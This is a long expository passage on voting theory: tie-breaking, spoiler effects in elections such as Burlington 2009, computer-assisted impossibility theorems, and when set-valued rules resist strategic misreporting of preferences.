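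*The Australian Vote* (2025) argues that the rules for breaking ties may be somewhat arbitrary because ties are so rare and show "a radical absence of social consensus". Australian elections generally break ties as Scottish council elections do, by going back to an earlier stage of the count and drawing lots only if that fails. The argument is sensible for a parliamentary election with tens of thousands of voters, but less convincing for a committee of ten, which would tie about once in four votes between evenly matched options. A committee that held one such vote a week would need its tie-breaker about thirteen times a year, which would give a chair with a casting vote a good deal of power.

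Bubboloni and Gori show that Borda, Copeland and minimax are guaranteed to return one winner only when there are two options and an odd number of voters. *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (2024) notes that two options can tie in a head-to-head comparison with 10 voters but not with 11, and that with 10 voters Stable Voting, a relative of the method that elected d in the Split Cycle example, produces fewer ties than minimax.

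A committee could choose its size with this in mind. Seven members who submit full rankings can choose fairly and efficiently among up to six options, whereas nine members can do so only between two. But if one of the seven is ill, the remaining six have no such guarantee for any number of options, so it is safer to agree on a tie-breaker as well.

### Whether a draw counts as fair

Part of the disagreement over single winners is therefore about facts a group can check. A council or club can count from its minutes how often its votes ended in exact ties, and how many of those the ballots could have broken. Requiring one winner sacrifices almost no fairness if such ties happen once in fifty years, but if they happen once a month, the choice of tie-breaker deserves as much attention as the choice of rule. Theorists who want to set exact ties aside can ask for quasi-resoluteness, which requires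 a single winner only when no two pairwise margins are equal.

The other part is about what fairness requires, which cannot be settled by counting how often ties occur. Drawing lots between a and b gives each the same chance and ignores who cast which ballot. For someone who thinks that equal chances are equal treatment, the impossibility theorem is only a reason to break ties at random. Others hold that the ballots alone should determine who wins, so that a second count of the same votes would always elect the same person. In a symmetric profile, no rule can do this without favouring a voter or an option, so people who reject both kinds of favouritism must accept a tie as the result.

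## Whether insisting on one winner lets losing candidates change the result

Setting exact ties aside, a voting rule can name one winner in every election without favouring any voter or option. But once there are four options, any such rule sometimes lets a new candidate make the previous winner lose, even though that winner beats the new candidate head to head. The theorem behind this grew out of the study of how one person chooses from a menu.

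### Shorter menus and longer menus

Contraction consistency requires that an option chosen from a menu also be chosen from any shorter menu that still contains it. Someone who orders fish when the menu offers fish, beef and pasta should still order fish when the beef has run out. Expansion consistency requires that an option chosen from each of two menus also be chosen from the two combined. Someone who picks fish over beef and fish over pasta should pick fish when all three are available. Both conditions allow a person to choose several options from one menu.

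The economist Amartya Sen proved that, with finitely many options, a person's choices meet these two conditions if and only if she chooses by a preference relation. This means there is a relation "at least as good as" under which she always chooses the options that are at least as good as everything else on the menu.

In voting, the menu is the set of candidates, and the voters' rankings stay fixed when it changes. Contraction consistency fails even with three voters and three candidates. In the even three-way cycle, a rule that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally must return all three candidates. Contraction consistency then requires b to remain a winner if c withdraws, but two of the three voters prefer a to b, so majority rule elects only a. Holliday and colleagues point out that electing the minority's choice would not help, because b must also remain a winner if a withdraws,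 and the minority's choice would then be c.

Expansion consistency is easier to satisfy, and Split Cycle, the top cycle and the uncovered set all satisfy it. The theorem uses a weaker version called binary expansion consistency. It requires a winner x to remain a winner after a new candidate y enters if x alone would win a two-way contest with y.

### Florida and Burlington

In Florida in 2000, George W. Bush received 2,912,790 votes for president, Al Gore 2,912,253 and Ralph Nader 97,488. Without Nader in the race, Gore would have won if Nader's supporters had given him at least 538 more votes than they gave Bush, a net gain of about one vote for every 181 supporters. Holliday and Pacuit think this likely, citing a 2003 study by Christopher Magee, and think it reasonable to assume that many more voters preferred Gore to Nader than the reverse. If both are true, plurality rule violated binary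 expansion consistency, because Nader's entry made Gore lose even though Gore would have beaten Nader head to head. But Florida's voters marked only one name, so both comparisons are inferences from polls and other evidence.

The 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, requires less guesswork because voters ranked the candidates. The city used instant-runoff voting, which is the single transferable vote for a single seat. Holliday and Pacuit use a simplified version of the election with 100 voters.

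| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 37 | Republican, Democrat, Progressive |
| 29 | Democrat, Progressive, Republican |
| 34 | Progressive, Democrat, Republican |

Without the Republican, the Democrat beats the Progressive by 66 to 34. With all three standing, the Democrat has the fewest first-place votes and is eliminated, and the Progressive then beats the Republican by 63 to 37. The Republican's presence changes the winner, even though he would also lose to the Democrat by 63 to 37.

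Not every change of this kind is a fault. In the fifteen-voter election, c beats a by 9 to 6 if b stays out. When b enters, Split Cycle and minimax elect a, so b changes the winner without winning. This does not violate binary expansion consistency, which protects a winner only against newcomers that the winner beats, because b beats c by 11 to 4. Holliday and Pacuit argue that a rule should not be designed to prevent changes like this one. That seems right, since b's entry revealed a majority against c that is the largest in the election.

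In both Florida and Burlington, a losing candidate was probably the Condorcet winner, and any rule that always elects Condorcet winners would have avoided the problem. Cases in which no candidate beats every other head-to-head are harder.

### Asking for one winner only when the margins differ

Quasi-resoluteness requires a single winner only when no two pairwise margins are equal. A tie between a and b also counts as a case of equal margins, because a's margin over b and b's margin over a are both zero.

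When all the pairwise margins differ, a fair rule can choose a single option, as Beat Path, minimax and Ranked Pairs all do. The symmetry objection doesn't apply in this case, because it depends on renaming options without changing the ballot counts. Any such renaming that moves an option also moves one pairwise margin to another pair, so those two margins would have to be equal.

Equal margins are rare in large electorates but unavoidable in small ones. Four options give six pairwise comparisons, and if every voter ranks every option, the margins are all odd or all even. The largest of six different margins must then be at least 11 if they are odd, or at least 12 if they are even and positive. No margin can exceed the number of voters, so with four options and fewer than 11 voters, quasi-resoluteness places no constraint on a rule.

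Holliday and colleagues prove that no rule can treat all voters equally and all options equally while satisfying both quasi-resoluteness and binary expansion consistency in every election with up to four options. Some rules can do so when there are at most three options. In a cycle of three, the winner of each two-way contest loses to the remaining option, so binary expansion consistency imposes no constraint. If there is no cycle and no head-to-head tie, there is a Condorcet winner, and electing that option satisfies both conditions.

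### Two candidates with the same claim

The four-option election in which Ranked Pairs and Beat Path chose different winners shows the problem. The margin between a and b did not matter there, but here b beats a by 2, so that all six margins differ. When three options form a cycle with different margins, Beat Path, minimax, Ranked Pairs and Split Cycle all elect the option with the smallest defeat.

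| If this option stays out | The others form this cycle | Winner | Winner against the missing option |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b beats c by 8, c beats d by 6, d beats b by 4 | b | b beats a by 2 |
| b | d beats a by 12, a beats c by 10, c beats d by 6 | d | d beats b by 4 |

When a enters, b must remain a winner because b beats a. When b enters, d must remain a winner because d beats b. A rule that returns only one of b and d therefore breaks binary expansion consistency.

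A less familiar rule might elect some other member of a three-way cycle. Holliday and colleagues handle this case by hand, with two extra assumptions. They assume that the result stays the same when every bloc of voters is multiplied by the same number, and when one ballot of every possible ranking is removed. These assumptions let them enlarge or shrink a cycle without changing which position in it wins.

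Their starting cycle has a beating b by 64, b beating c by 16, and c beating a by 8. If the rule elects a, they can add a fourth option that causes the same conflict as the table. If it elects b, they add d, which loses to b by 512 and beats a by 128. With a's win over b, this makes a cycle eight times as large as the original, with d in b's old position. The rule must therefore elect d when c is absent, just as it elects b when d is absent. Since b beats d, and they can have d beat c, both b and d must win the full election.

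If the rule elects c, the proof adds a candidate d who loses to c by 4 and beats b by 2. Since b beats c by 16, these three form the original cycle with every margin divided by four and d in c's position. If d also beats a, then c and d must both win. The rule has no other candidate to elect, so every case ends with two winners even though all six margins differ.

The result depends on treating options equally. Suppose a committee fixes an agenda order and elects the first option that doesn't lose to any later one. This rule always picks one winner and satisfies binary expansion consistency, but it isn't neutral. With the order a, b, c, d, it elects c in the four-option election, although a beats c by 10 and b beats c by 8.

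### What the computers established

The full theorem drops the two extra assumptions, which leaves far too many cases to check by hand. Holliday and colleagues used a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a list of logical clauses can all be true at once. They wrote the conditions as 38,092 clauses about elections with two to four options and different even margins from 2 to 12. The solver found that no choice of winners satisfies them all.

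That result covers only rules that depend solely on the margins. A pen-and-paper proof extends it to every other rule. The proof turns each pattern of margins into a standard set of ballots and applies the original rule to them, which produces a new rule that depends only on margins. When someone renames or removes an option, the ballots must change to match. McGarvey's construction, described earlier, does not guarantee this, so the paper develops another.

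Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, confirmed that the clauses correctly express the problem. This check used a smaller set of 716 patterns of margins, which was still enough for a contradiction. Lean did not check the solver's search, but several standard solvers gave the same answer, and they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way.

The paper leaves open how many voters are needed for the conflict. Its proof uses 288, and the argument about distinct margins shows that at least 11 are needed.

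### Adding a beaten candidate without adding winners

One response is to allow more than one winner and require only that the set of winners not grow without good reason. In a companion theorem, Holliday and colleagues require that adding a candidate who loses head to head to a current winner not increase the number of winners.

Split Cycle violates this condition in the four-option election. Without a, it returns only b. When a is added and loses to b, Split Cycle returns both b and d, because adding a creates a cycle that cancels c's win over d.

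The theorem also assumes equal treatment of voters and options, binary expansion consistency, and a single winner between two options unless they tie. No rule can meet all these conditions with up to six options, but one can with up to five. The SAT solver established both results for rules that depend only on which option wins each comparison, and a proof on paper extends the impossibility to all rules. The Lean check did not cover this theorem.

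A proof by hand needs seven options. It starts with an even cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so all three must win. It then replaces a with three copies that form an even cycle among themselves. Option c must still win because it beats every copy, and the copies must all win or all lose. If the copies win, there are at least four winners instead of three, even though the added copies lost to c. If c wins alone, we can add d, which loses to c but beats b and the copies. Because d must be among the winners in the even cycle of b, c and d, it must also win here, and one winner becomes two. Otherwise, b and c win together, and adding a copy of c and one more option leads to a similar contradiction.

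### Which property each rule gives up

The theorem about four options explains why familiar rules fall into separate groups.

| Rules | One winner whenever all margins differ | A winner survives every newcomer it beats |
|---|---|---|
| Beat Path, minimax, Ranked Pairs | Yes | No |
| Split Cycle, top cycle, uncovered set | No | Yes |
| Plurality, Borda, instant-runoff voting | No | No |

Split Cycle, the uncovered set and the top cycle, all in the middle row, offer the same protection against spoilers, but Split Cycle returns far fewer winners on average. Holliday and Pacuit estimated the average number of winners when a very large electorate ranks the candidates at random. With ten candidates, Split Cycle returned 1.16, the uncovered set 2.46 and the top cycle 4.68. With thirty, the averages were 1.62, 6.82 and 22.94.

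People who want a single winner can reply that binary expansion consistency requires more than protection against spoilers. A spoiler, in the ordinary sense, loses, but when b enters the four-option election, minimax switches from d to b, so b wins. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) defines immunity to spoilers so that it forbids only the cases in which the newcomer also loses, and proves that minimax satisfies it. If a has the smallest worst defeat and beats the newcomer, then a's worst defeat stays the same and no existing rival's can shrink, so only the newcomer could overtake a.

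This is a good reply for minimax, though minimax can still elect an option that loses to every other option. The reply does not work for Ranked Pairs, whose winner changes from b to d when a enters the four-option election, even though b beats a. Beat Path also fails this weaker test in other elections.

### Letting one claim override another

In *Stable Voting*, Holliday and Pacuit (2021) suggest a different compromise. A candidate who beats some rival, and would win if that rival were not running, has a good claim to be elected, but another candidate's claim of the same kind can override it. In the four-option election, b's claim rests on beating a by 2, and d's on beating b by 4. Stable Voting, a refinement of Split Cycle, elects d because 4 is larger. It always elects one winner when all the margins differ.

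Beat Path and Ranked Pairs fail even this weaker test. In one example, both elect A from four candidates. When a fifth candidate, E, enters and loses to A by 20, Beat Path elects B and Ranked Pairs elects C, while Stable Voting still elects A. A has a claim to win because it won without E and beats E, and neither B nor C has a claim of this kind under the rule that elects it. I think this example is a better objection to the two older methods than the impossibility theorem, because A loses under them even though no other candidate has an equally good claim.

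Under Stable Voting, moving a winner up on a ballot can occasionally make that winner lose, although in simulations with six candidates and up to 51 voters this happened far less often than under instant-runoff voting. The method also has to work out who would win after removing each of various candidates, which limited its inventors' program to about 20 serious contenders.

River, another refinement of Split Cycle, protects against a narrower kind of interference. In *The River Method*, Döring, Brill and Heitzig (2025) argue that adding an option z should not change the result if every voter ranks z below the same existing option y. Otherwise someone could change the result by nominating an option that nobody prefers to y. River accepts pairwise wins from largest to smallest, as Ranked Pairs does, but also skips any win over an option if it has already accepted another win over that option.

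When all margins differ, River accepts y's win over z first because it is unanimous. Anyone who ranks z above some option w also ranks y above w, so River considers y's win over w before z's win over w. If it accepts y's win, w already has a defeat, so River skips z's win. If it rejects y's win, either w already has a defeat or the win would complete a cycle, and the same reason rules out z's win. So none of z's wins affects the result.

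Döring and colleagues show that Split Cycle, Ranked Pairs, Beat Path and Stable Voting all lack this protection. But the theorem about four options still applies to River. It elects d in the four-option election and b when a is absent, so adding a makes b lose.

### When a tie-break follows

Supporters of set-valued rules can say that Split Cycle never drops a winner because of a newcomer whom that winner beats. In the four-option election, it returns both b and d. But a group filling one office still has to choose between them, and the newcomer can still affect who wins. If a does not run, b wins outright. If a runs, a random draw between b and d gives b only a 50% chance, and a runoff among the same voters elects d, who beats b by 4. Either way, a's entry harms b without a winning, even though b beats a.

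Using the ballots more cleverly cannot prevent this in every election. If a tie-breaker treats voters and options equally and always leaves one winner when the margins differ, then Split Cycle and the tie-breaker together form a rule to which the theorem applies. The protection matters more when the last step adds new information, such as interviews with the remaining applicants, because b then gets further consideration that a decisive rule might have denied. It matters much less when the group fills the office by lot.

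How often this matters depends on how often elections lack a Condorcet winner. When there is one, a rule that always elects Condorcet winners cannot violate binary expansion consistency. Holliday and Pacuit report that in July 2021 a database kept by FairVote, an American organisation, contained 149 instant-runoff elections with enough public data to check for a Condorcet winner. All of them had one, and instant-runoff voting elected that candidate in every case except Burlington.

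They also found a real cycle in the rankings from the 2007 council election in Govan, a ward of Glasgow. Stephen Dornan beat John Flanagan by 602 votes, Flanagan beat Allison Hunter by 86, and Hunter beat Dornan by 21. Each of the three beat all eight other candidates. If the ward had been filling a single seat, Split Cycle and all its refinements would have elected Dornan. Hunter would have won without Flanagan, but she had no claim to keep winning once he entered, because he beat her.

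## Whether returning a set makes lying about preferences less profitable

A voter who submits a false ranking can change who wins, just as a new candidate can. The examples so far have assumed honest ballots, but that assumption is risky if voters can get a better result by lying. Supporters of set-valued rules hope that voters gain less from lying when a rule can return ties, because the best-known theorem about lying covers only rules that always name one winner.

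### A lie that pays

*Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (Brandt and Lederer, 2021) gives an example with five voters. The fifth voter ranks b first.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, c |
| 2 | c, a, b |
| Dana | b, c, a |

Suppose the group uses plurality and breaks ties alphabetically. Options a and c have two first places each, so a wins, which is the worst result for Dana. If she lies and puts c first, c wins by three to two, which she prefers.

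A rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a better result by submitting a false ballot. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that only dictatorships are strategyproof among rules that always name exactly one winner, accept any ranking from any voter, and allow at least three options to win. A dictatorship always elects the favourite of one particular voter.

Critics of the theorem mostly objected to its assumption of a single winner. Peter Gärdenfors called it "rather restrictive and unnatural" in 1976, and Jerry Kelly called it unreasonable a year later. Endriss (2023) observes in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* that no natural voting rule always names one winner without a tie-breaker. The assumption also conflicts with treating voters and options equally, as the even split between two options showed.

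Duggan and Schwartz (2000) note in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs* that a rule and its tie-breaker together always produce one winner, so the theorem covers the combination. But voters often can't predict how a tie will be broken, so those who could benefit from lying may not know it. When the US House of Representatives had to choose the winner of the 1824 presidential election, its choice surprised some voters more than others.

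Dana still has an incentive to lie without the tie-breaker. Plurality then returns both a and c if she is honest, but only c if she lies. Lying cannot make her worse off, and it makes her better off if a would have won the tie.

### When is one set better than another?

Other changes are harder to judge. In Dana's election, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, so the top cycle contains all three options. If Dana puts c first, c beats both the others by three to two, and the rule returns c alone. Her lie removes a, which she likes least, but also b, her favourite. To say whether she gains, we need a way to compare sets.

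Kelly proposed a very cautious comparison in 1977. One set is better than another for a voter if she likes every member of the first at least as much as every member of the second, and some member of the first strictly more than some member of the second. By this standard, Dana neither gains nor loses when the result changes from a, b and c to c alone. The two sets are not comparable for her, because she likes c less than b but more than a.

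A bolder approach is to assume that a voter is either an optimist, who judges a set by its best member, or a pessimist, who judges it by its worst. Dana's lie helps her if she is a pessimist, because it changes the worst possible winner from a to c, but it hurts her if she is an optimist.

The next table applies both approaches to the same lie under several rules.

| Rule | Result if Dana is honest | Result if she lies | Gain by Kelly's comparison | Gain for an optimist or a pessimist |
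|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | a, c | c | Yes | Pessimist |
| Minimax | a, c | c | Yes | Pessimist |
| Split Cycle | a, c | c | Yes | Pessimist |
| Borda | a | a, c | Yes | Optimist |
| Top cycle, uncovered set, bipartisan set | a, b, c | c | No | Pessimist |

The last three rules prevent a gain by Kelly's comparison only because their result under honest voting includes b. Split Cycle excludes b because a beats it by the largest margin in the cycle, so its smaller set contains nothing that Dana prefers to the result she gets by lying.

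Duggan and Schwartz proved that the bolder approach leads to nearly the same result as the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Ianovski (2016), in *Two statements of the Duggan-Schwartz theorem*, gives the version that people usually quote, which is due to Alan Taylor. Suppose there are at least three options, the rule can return each of them alone, and neither an optimist nor a pessimist can gain by lying. Then there is a voter whose first choice is always among the winners. Theorists call such a voter a nominator.

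A nominator is weaker than a dictator, because the rule may return other options too. The omninomination rule makes everyone a nominator by returning every option that somebody ranks first, and neither optimists nor pessimists can gain by lying under it. But *Condorcet's Principle and the Preference Reversal Paradox* (2017) notes that a rule cannot have a nominator if it returns only the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. If everyone except one voter ranks y first, y is the Condorcet winner and the rule leaves out the remaining voter's favourite. Under every rule of this kind, therefore, an optimist or a pessimist can sometimes gain by lying.

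Duggan and Schwartz derive the same theorem from expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their chances, instead of assuming that voters are optimists or pessimists. They count a lie as profitable if, whatever chances the voter assigns to the tied options, the lie would raise her expected utility under some set of values consistent with her ranking.

Suppose Dana gets a tie between a, b and c if she is honest and c for certain if she lies, and she thinks each tied option has a one-third chance of winning. If she values b at 10, c at 9 and a at 0, the tie is worth about 6.3 to her, so she does better by lying. If she values c at only 1, the tie is worth about 3.7, so she does better by being honest. Duggan and Schwartz count her lie as profitable because she might hold the first set of values, while Kelly's comparison does not because she might hold the second.

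Brandt and Lederer object that the bolder results rely on voters who prefer their middle option to the set of their best and worst options, and that such voters may not exist. This objection seems too generous to the rules, because many voters dread one candidate and would give up some chance of their favourite to be rid of that candidate. A rule that passes Kelly's test still gives these voters a reason to lie. It only ensures that no voter has a lie that might help and cannot hurt them, whatever the tie-breaker.

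### Rules that pass the cautious test

Plurality, Borda and Copeland don't provide even that modest guarantee. Brandt (2010), in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, proves that several set-valued rules do when every voter submits a strict ranking, including the top cycle, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set. The uncovered set and the essential set, which generalises the bipartisan set, also provide the guarantee.

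The proof relies on set-monotonicity, which requires the result to stay the same when a voter lowers an option on her ballot that the rule did not return. Suppose that a lie changes the result from Y to X, and that the liar likes every member of X at least as much as every member of Y. Brandt constructs a third ballot for her. It lists first the options she truly likes at least as much as the worst member of X, in the order of her false ballot, and then the other options in her true order.

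No member of Y has fallen below an option that it was above on her honest ballot, so the result must still be Y. The same is true of the members of X relative to her false ballot, so the result must also be X. X and Y are therefore the same set, and the lie did not change the result.

The same reasoning shows that a group of voters cannot all gain by lying together. For rules that use only the pairwise margins, it also shows that voters cannot gain by abstaining.

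The uncovered set does not satisfy set-monotonicity, but voters still cannot gain by lying, as judged by Kelly's comparison. This is because the uncovered set always contains the minimal covering set and returns a single option only when there is a Condorcet winner. Adding options to a set that already has several members can never create a new gain by Kelly's comparison.

Kelly's comparison assumes that voters know nothing about how a tie will be broken, but most voters know a little more than that. Suppose a chair will pick her own favourite from the tied options and nobody else knows her ranking. A voter then has good reason to remove his least favourite option from the set if he can leave the others in place. If the chair would have picked that option, she now picks something he likes better, and otherwise her choice is the same. This is a gain under a comparison attributed to Peter Fishburn,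 but not under Kelly's.

This small change excludes most of the rules that passed. Brandt and Lederer prove that the top cycle is the only rule that resists lies when voters compare sets by Fishburn's comparison, relies on pairwise margins alone, can return any set of options, and gives the same result when every ballot is duplicated. In the simulations with ten candidates described earlier, the top cycle returned almost twice as many winners as the uncovered set, so the additional protection makes the result much less decisive.

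The top cycle sometimes includes options that every voter ranks below the same alternative. Brandt and Lederer point out that a group can remove these options first and then take the top cycle of the rest. The new rule still resists lies under Fishburn's comparison, though it no longer depends on the margins alone.

### Voters who are indifferent

These results assume that no voter is indifferent between two options. In *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer (2021) see little justification for this assumption. A voter who cares strongly about the environment may find all parties that deny climate change equally unacceptable, and few people could put twenty options in a strict order.

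If voters may be indifferent between options, no rule that returns only the Condorcet winner whenever one exists can pass Kelly's test. Brandt's proof needs only nine voters when there are three options.

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 2 | b and c level, then a |
| 2 | a and c level, then b |
| 2 | a and b level, then c |
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 1 | b, c, a |
| 1 | c, a, b |

The rule has to return something, so suppose its result includes b. The two voters in the second row like b least and are indifferent between a and c. If both of them submit the ranking a, c, b instead, a beats b by 4 to 3 and beats c by 5 to 4, so the rule must return a alone.

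The two voters change their ballots one after the other. At one of these two steps b drops out of the result, and the voter who changed ballots at that step gains, because everything left in the result is as good as possible for that voter. If b drops out at the second step, the profitable lie occurs in an election where the first voter's new ballot is honest. If the rule had returned a or c instead of b, another pair of voters could have done the same.

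The top cycle, the uncovered set, the minimal covering set and the essential set all lose their protection against profitable lying when voters can be indifferent between alternatives. Indifference makes lying easier because a voter who likes a and c equally can promote either one to defeat b without giving anything up.

Brandt and colleagues show that four voters are enough for this result, then ask which rules can still pass Kelly's test. They prove three theorems that together cover nearly all the rules theorists commonly study.

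The first theorem is about rank-based rules, such as plurality, which use only the positions each option occupies on the ballots. With at least four options and three voters, no such rule can be both strategyproof by Kelly's comparison and Pareto-optimal. A rule is Pareto-optimal if it never returns an option when some alternative is at least as good for every voter and better for at least one.

The proof begins with three elections. Options within brackets are level.

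| Election | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (a, b), (c, d) | (c, d), (a, b) | a, (b, c, d) |
| Second | (a, c), (b, d) | (b, d), (a, c) | a, (b, c, d) |
| Third | (a, d), (b, c) | (b, c), (a, d) | a, (b, c, d) |

Each option occupies the same positions in all three elections, though not always on the same voters' ballots. Option b, for example, is always in the top pair on one ballot, in the bottom pair on another, and tied with two others on voter 3's ballot. A rank-based rule must therefore return the same result in all three elections.

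In the first election, voters 1 and 2 are indifferent between a and b, and voter 3 prefers a, so a Pareto-optimal rule cannot return b. Likewise, it cannot return c in the second election or d in the third. The rule must return a alone in all three, although voter 2's favourites in the first election are c and d.

The rest of the proof shows that a strategyproof rule cannot ignore a voter like this. If the rule can leave out all of one voter's favourites, the other voters can impose their own choice whenever they agree. Brandt and colleagues then change the ballots one at a time, using the fact that no voter can gain by lying to limit what the rule may return. They eventually reach an election in which a must win alone. This contradicts Pareto-optimality because one voter prefers b to a and everyone else is indifferent between them.

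The second theorem covers support-based rules, which use only the number of voters who strictly prefer each option to each other option. If such a rule is strategyproof and Pareto-optimal, and there are at least three options, it must always return at least one favourite of every voter. One voter in a thousand can therefore put an option in the returned set even if the other 999 rank it last. The best-known rule that meets the theorem's conditions is the Pareto rule, which returns every Pareto-optimal option.

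In the third theorem, Brandt and colleagues prove that with at least three options and four voters, every strategyproof rule that can return each option alone sometimes returns the Condorcet loser. In the 21-voter election described earlier, for example, the Pareto rule returns every option except D, including A, which 13 voters rank last. A rule can avoid returning the Condorcet loser by returning everything else, but with four options it would then always return at least three, even if all the voters agreed on the best one.

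### What the protection costs

The rules that survive these theorems mostly do so by returning so many options that Kelly's comparison cannot rank one returned set above another, rather than by detecting or punishing lies. Brandt gives an extreme case for strict rankings. Any rule that always returns more than m/2 + 1 of the m options passes Kelly's test, however it chooses them, even if it always picks the least popular ones. With eight options, that means returning at least six. Any two sets of six share at least four options, so a voter with a strict ranking cannot like every member of one set at least as much as every member of the other.

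Sometimes a rule can discourage lying while giving up less. For strict rankings, Brandt and colleagues describe a rule that returns the two options with the most first places, plus any option tied with the second. If everyone ranks the same option first, it returns only that option. The rule passes Kelly's test. In Dana's election, it returns a and c whether or not she lies. A group that already plans to hold a runoff would lose little by using it, but a group in which 90% favour the same option would still have to consider a second one.

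When a group is filling an office, these rules postpone much of the decision in exchange for a guarantee about honesty. The exchange is especially poor when voters may be indifferent between options, because the longer list may include the Condorcet loser, the option that loses to every other head to head. The group can easily reject that option at an interview or in a runoff, but might pick it if it draws lots.

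### When somebody breaks the tie

A group with one office to fill must still pick one option from the set. If everyone knows the tie-breaker, the rule and tie-breaker together always produce one winner, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies again. Suppose Dana's group uses the top cycle and breaks ties alphabetically. The winner is a if she votes honestly and c if she lies, as under plurality, so she gains by lying even though the top cycle passes Kelly's test.

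Berker and colleagues measure how much a voter can gain by lying. They ask how many additional voters casting the liar's honest ballot would be enough, even in the worst case, to guarantee a result at least as good as the best lie would produce. A fixed order of the candidates breaks any ties.

| Rule | Additional honest ballots needed, with n voters and m options |
|---|---|
| Borda | m − 2 |
| Plurality | about n/2 |
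| Rules that use only the list of pairwise winners, such as the top cycle | at least n − 2 |
| Pareto rule, omninomination rule | no number is enough |

With 1,000 voters and five candidates, three extra ballots are enough to make up for any lie under Borda, while the top cycle can require at least 998. Berker and colleagues also prove that no rule that treats voters equally and allows every candidate to win can guarantee that fewer than m − 2 extra ballots will be enough for every size of electorate, where m is the number of candidates.

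Suppose that under the omninomination rule one voter ranks the options c, a, b and another ranks b first. The rule returns b and c, and b wins alphabetically. If the first voter puts a on top instead, the rule returns a and b, and a wins, which that voter prefers to b. If the first voter stays honest, adding any number of honest ballots with c on top, even a million, would still leave b the winner, because c is already in the set.

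These results almost reverse the earlier verdict. Borda fails Kelly's test but limits the gain from lying the most, while the two rules that pass even when voters are indifferent limit it the least once a known order breaks the tie. These are worst cases, and most lies would gain a voter much less. Still, a group that has to fill an office should give these results more weight than Kelly's test, because its members care about who finally wins.

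A supporter of set-valued rules could reply that the group should keep the tie-breaker unpredictable. That would discourage some lies, but it would also let whoever breaks the tie choose freely among the tied options, which fixing the tie-breaking method before the vote is meant to prevent.

A public draw avoids this problem because everyone knows the method and nobody controls the result, but it also lets voters calculate whether a lie would benefit them. If an even draw settles Dana's three-way tie, she gains by lying to make c, her second choice, win whenever she values c at more than the average of the three options. This happens when the gap between her second and third choices is larger than the gap between her first and second.

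Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, examines whether a rule can keep at least some kinds of voters from gaining by lying. One of his rules elects any option that a majority ranks first, and otherwise draws evenly among the options that somebody ranks first. Nobody gains by lying under this rule if every voter likes her favourite much more than her second choice. With three options, the gap between her first and second choices only has to be at least as large as the gap between her second and third.

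Rules that always elect a Condorcet winner do much worse. Lederer finds that such a rule can be safe with three options if voters' values are evenly spaced, so that Dana, for instance, would be indifferent between the draw and c. With four or more options, no such rule is safe for any set of values that meets a mild symmetry condition. This result applies to the top cycle, the uncovered set and the similar rules that passed Kelly's test with strict rankings, since they all elect a Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

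Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility*, study voters who rank sets by expected utility because somebody will later choose one option from the set. The rule may itself be random, but if all voters like the same set best, it must return that set. When voters can have different views of how likely each option is to be the final choice, the only such rules that are strategyproof are random dictatorships.

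When all voters treat the options in a set as equally likely, slightly more is possible. The rule can pick two voters by lot and return both of their favourites. With three options and at least four voters, some other rules also make lying unprofitable, but with four or more options, no others do. Returning a set therefore does very little to stop voters who think about the final draw from gaining by lying. Karmokar and colleagues also cite a 2022 result by Felix Brandt and others that, when ballots allow indifference, every Pareto-optimal rule that treats voters equally rewards some lie once a lottery or a fixed order breaks the ties.

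### When the set is the final result

The objection about tie-breaking does not apply if nobody later chooses from the set. Basu Mallik and colleagues study where to put an unwelcome facility, such as a landfill, along a line. Each resident has a worst location and likes sites better the farther they are from it on either side, so everyone's favourite site is one of the two ends. If the rule treats residents equally and may return only sites that are somebody's favourite, the result must be the left end, the right end, or both.

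The strategyproof rules then use two thresholds. With nine residents and thresholds of four and six, for example, the rule returns the left end if at most three residents prefer the right, both ends if four or five do, and the right end if six or more do. A resident who prefers the right and pretends otherwise can only move the result toward the left. Basu Mallik and colleagues prove that even a group of residents cannot gain by lying together.

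This is a much stronger guarantee than Kelly's test provides, but it assumes that residents rank "both ends" between the two single ends. That is reasonable if both ends merely remain under consideration. If the town will build two landfills, a resident may well prefer either one alone to both. Suppose four of the nine residents prefer the right end, so the rule returns both. If one of the four claims to prefer the left, only three still support the right, and the town builds a single landfill on the left. The lie benefits that resident if they would rather have one landfill on the left than one at each end.

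Other elections must return a set of a fixed size, as when ancient Rome elected two consuls. The Duggan-Schwartz theorem does not cover them, because they can never return one option alone. *Manipulability of consular election rules* (Ianovski and Wilson, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion for committees of two: a strategyproof rule must have a dictator unless it amounts to two separate single-winner rules whose possible winners do not overlap.

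## Whether voters should be able to reject every option

Most voting rules let voters decide which option wins but not whether any option should win. Plurality, Borda and Split Cycle use only voters' comparisons among the candidates, so they return a winner even if every voter thinks all the candidates are unfit. Even a Condorcet winner can be an option that most voters disapprove of. In the earlier 26-voter election, 17 voters disapproved of the option that beat both others.

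A group can let voters reject every candidate by adding "none of these" to the ballot and counting it like another candidate. Or it can set an approval threshold, so that nobody wins without the approval of, say, a majority. The two methods can give different results for the same set of voter opinions.

### Forty votes for X

Suppose 100 people vote for a mayor. X gets 40 votes, Y gets 25, and 35 people choose "none". Everyone who did not vote for X finds X unacceptable.

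If the option with the most votes wins, X becomes mayor even though 60 of the 100 voters find X unacceptable, because those 60 split their votes between Y and "none". If Y had withdrawn and Y's supporters had chosen "none", X would have lost to it by 60 to 40. Y's candidacy therefore helps X, whom all of Y's supporters want to keep out.

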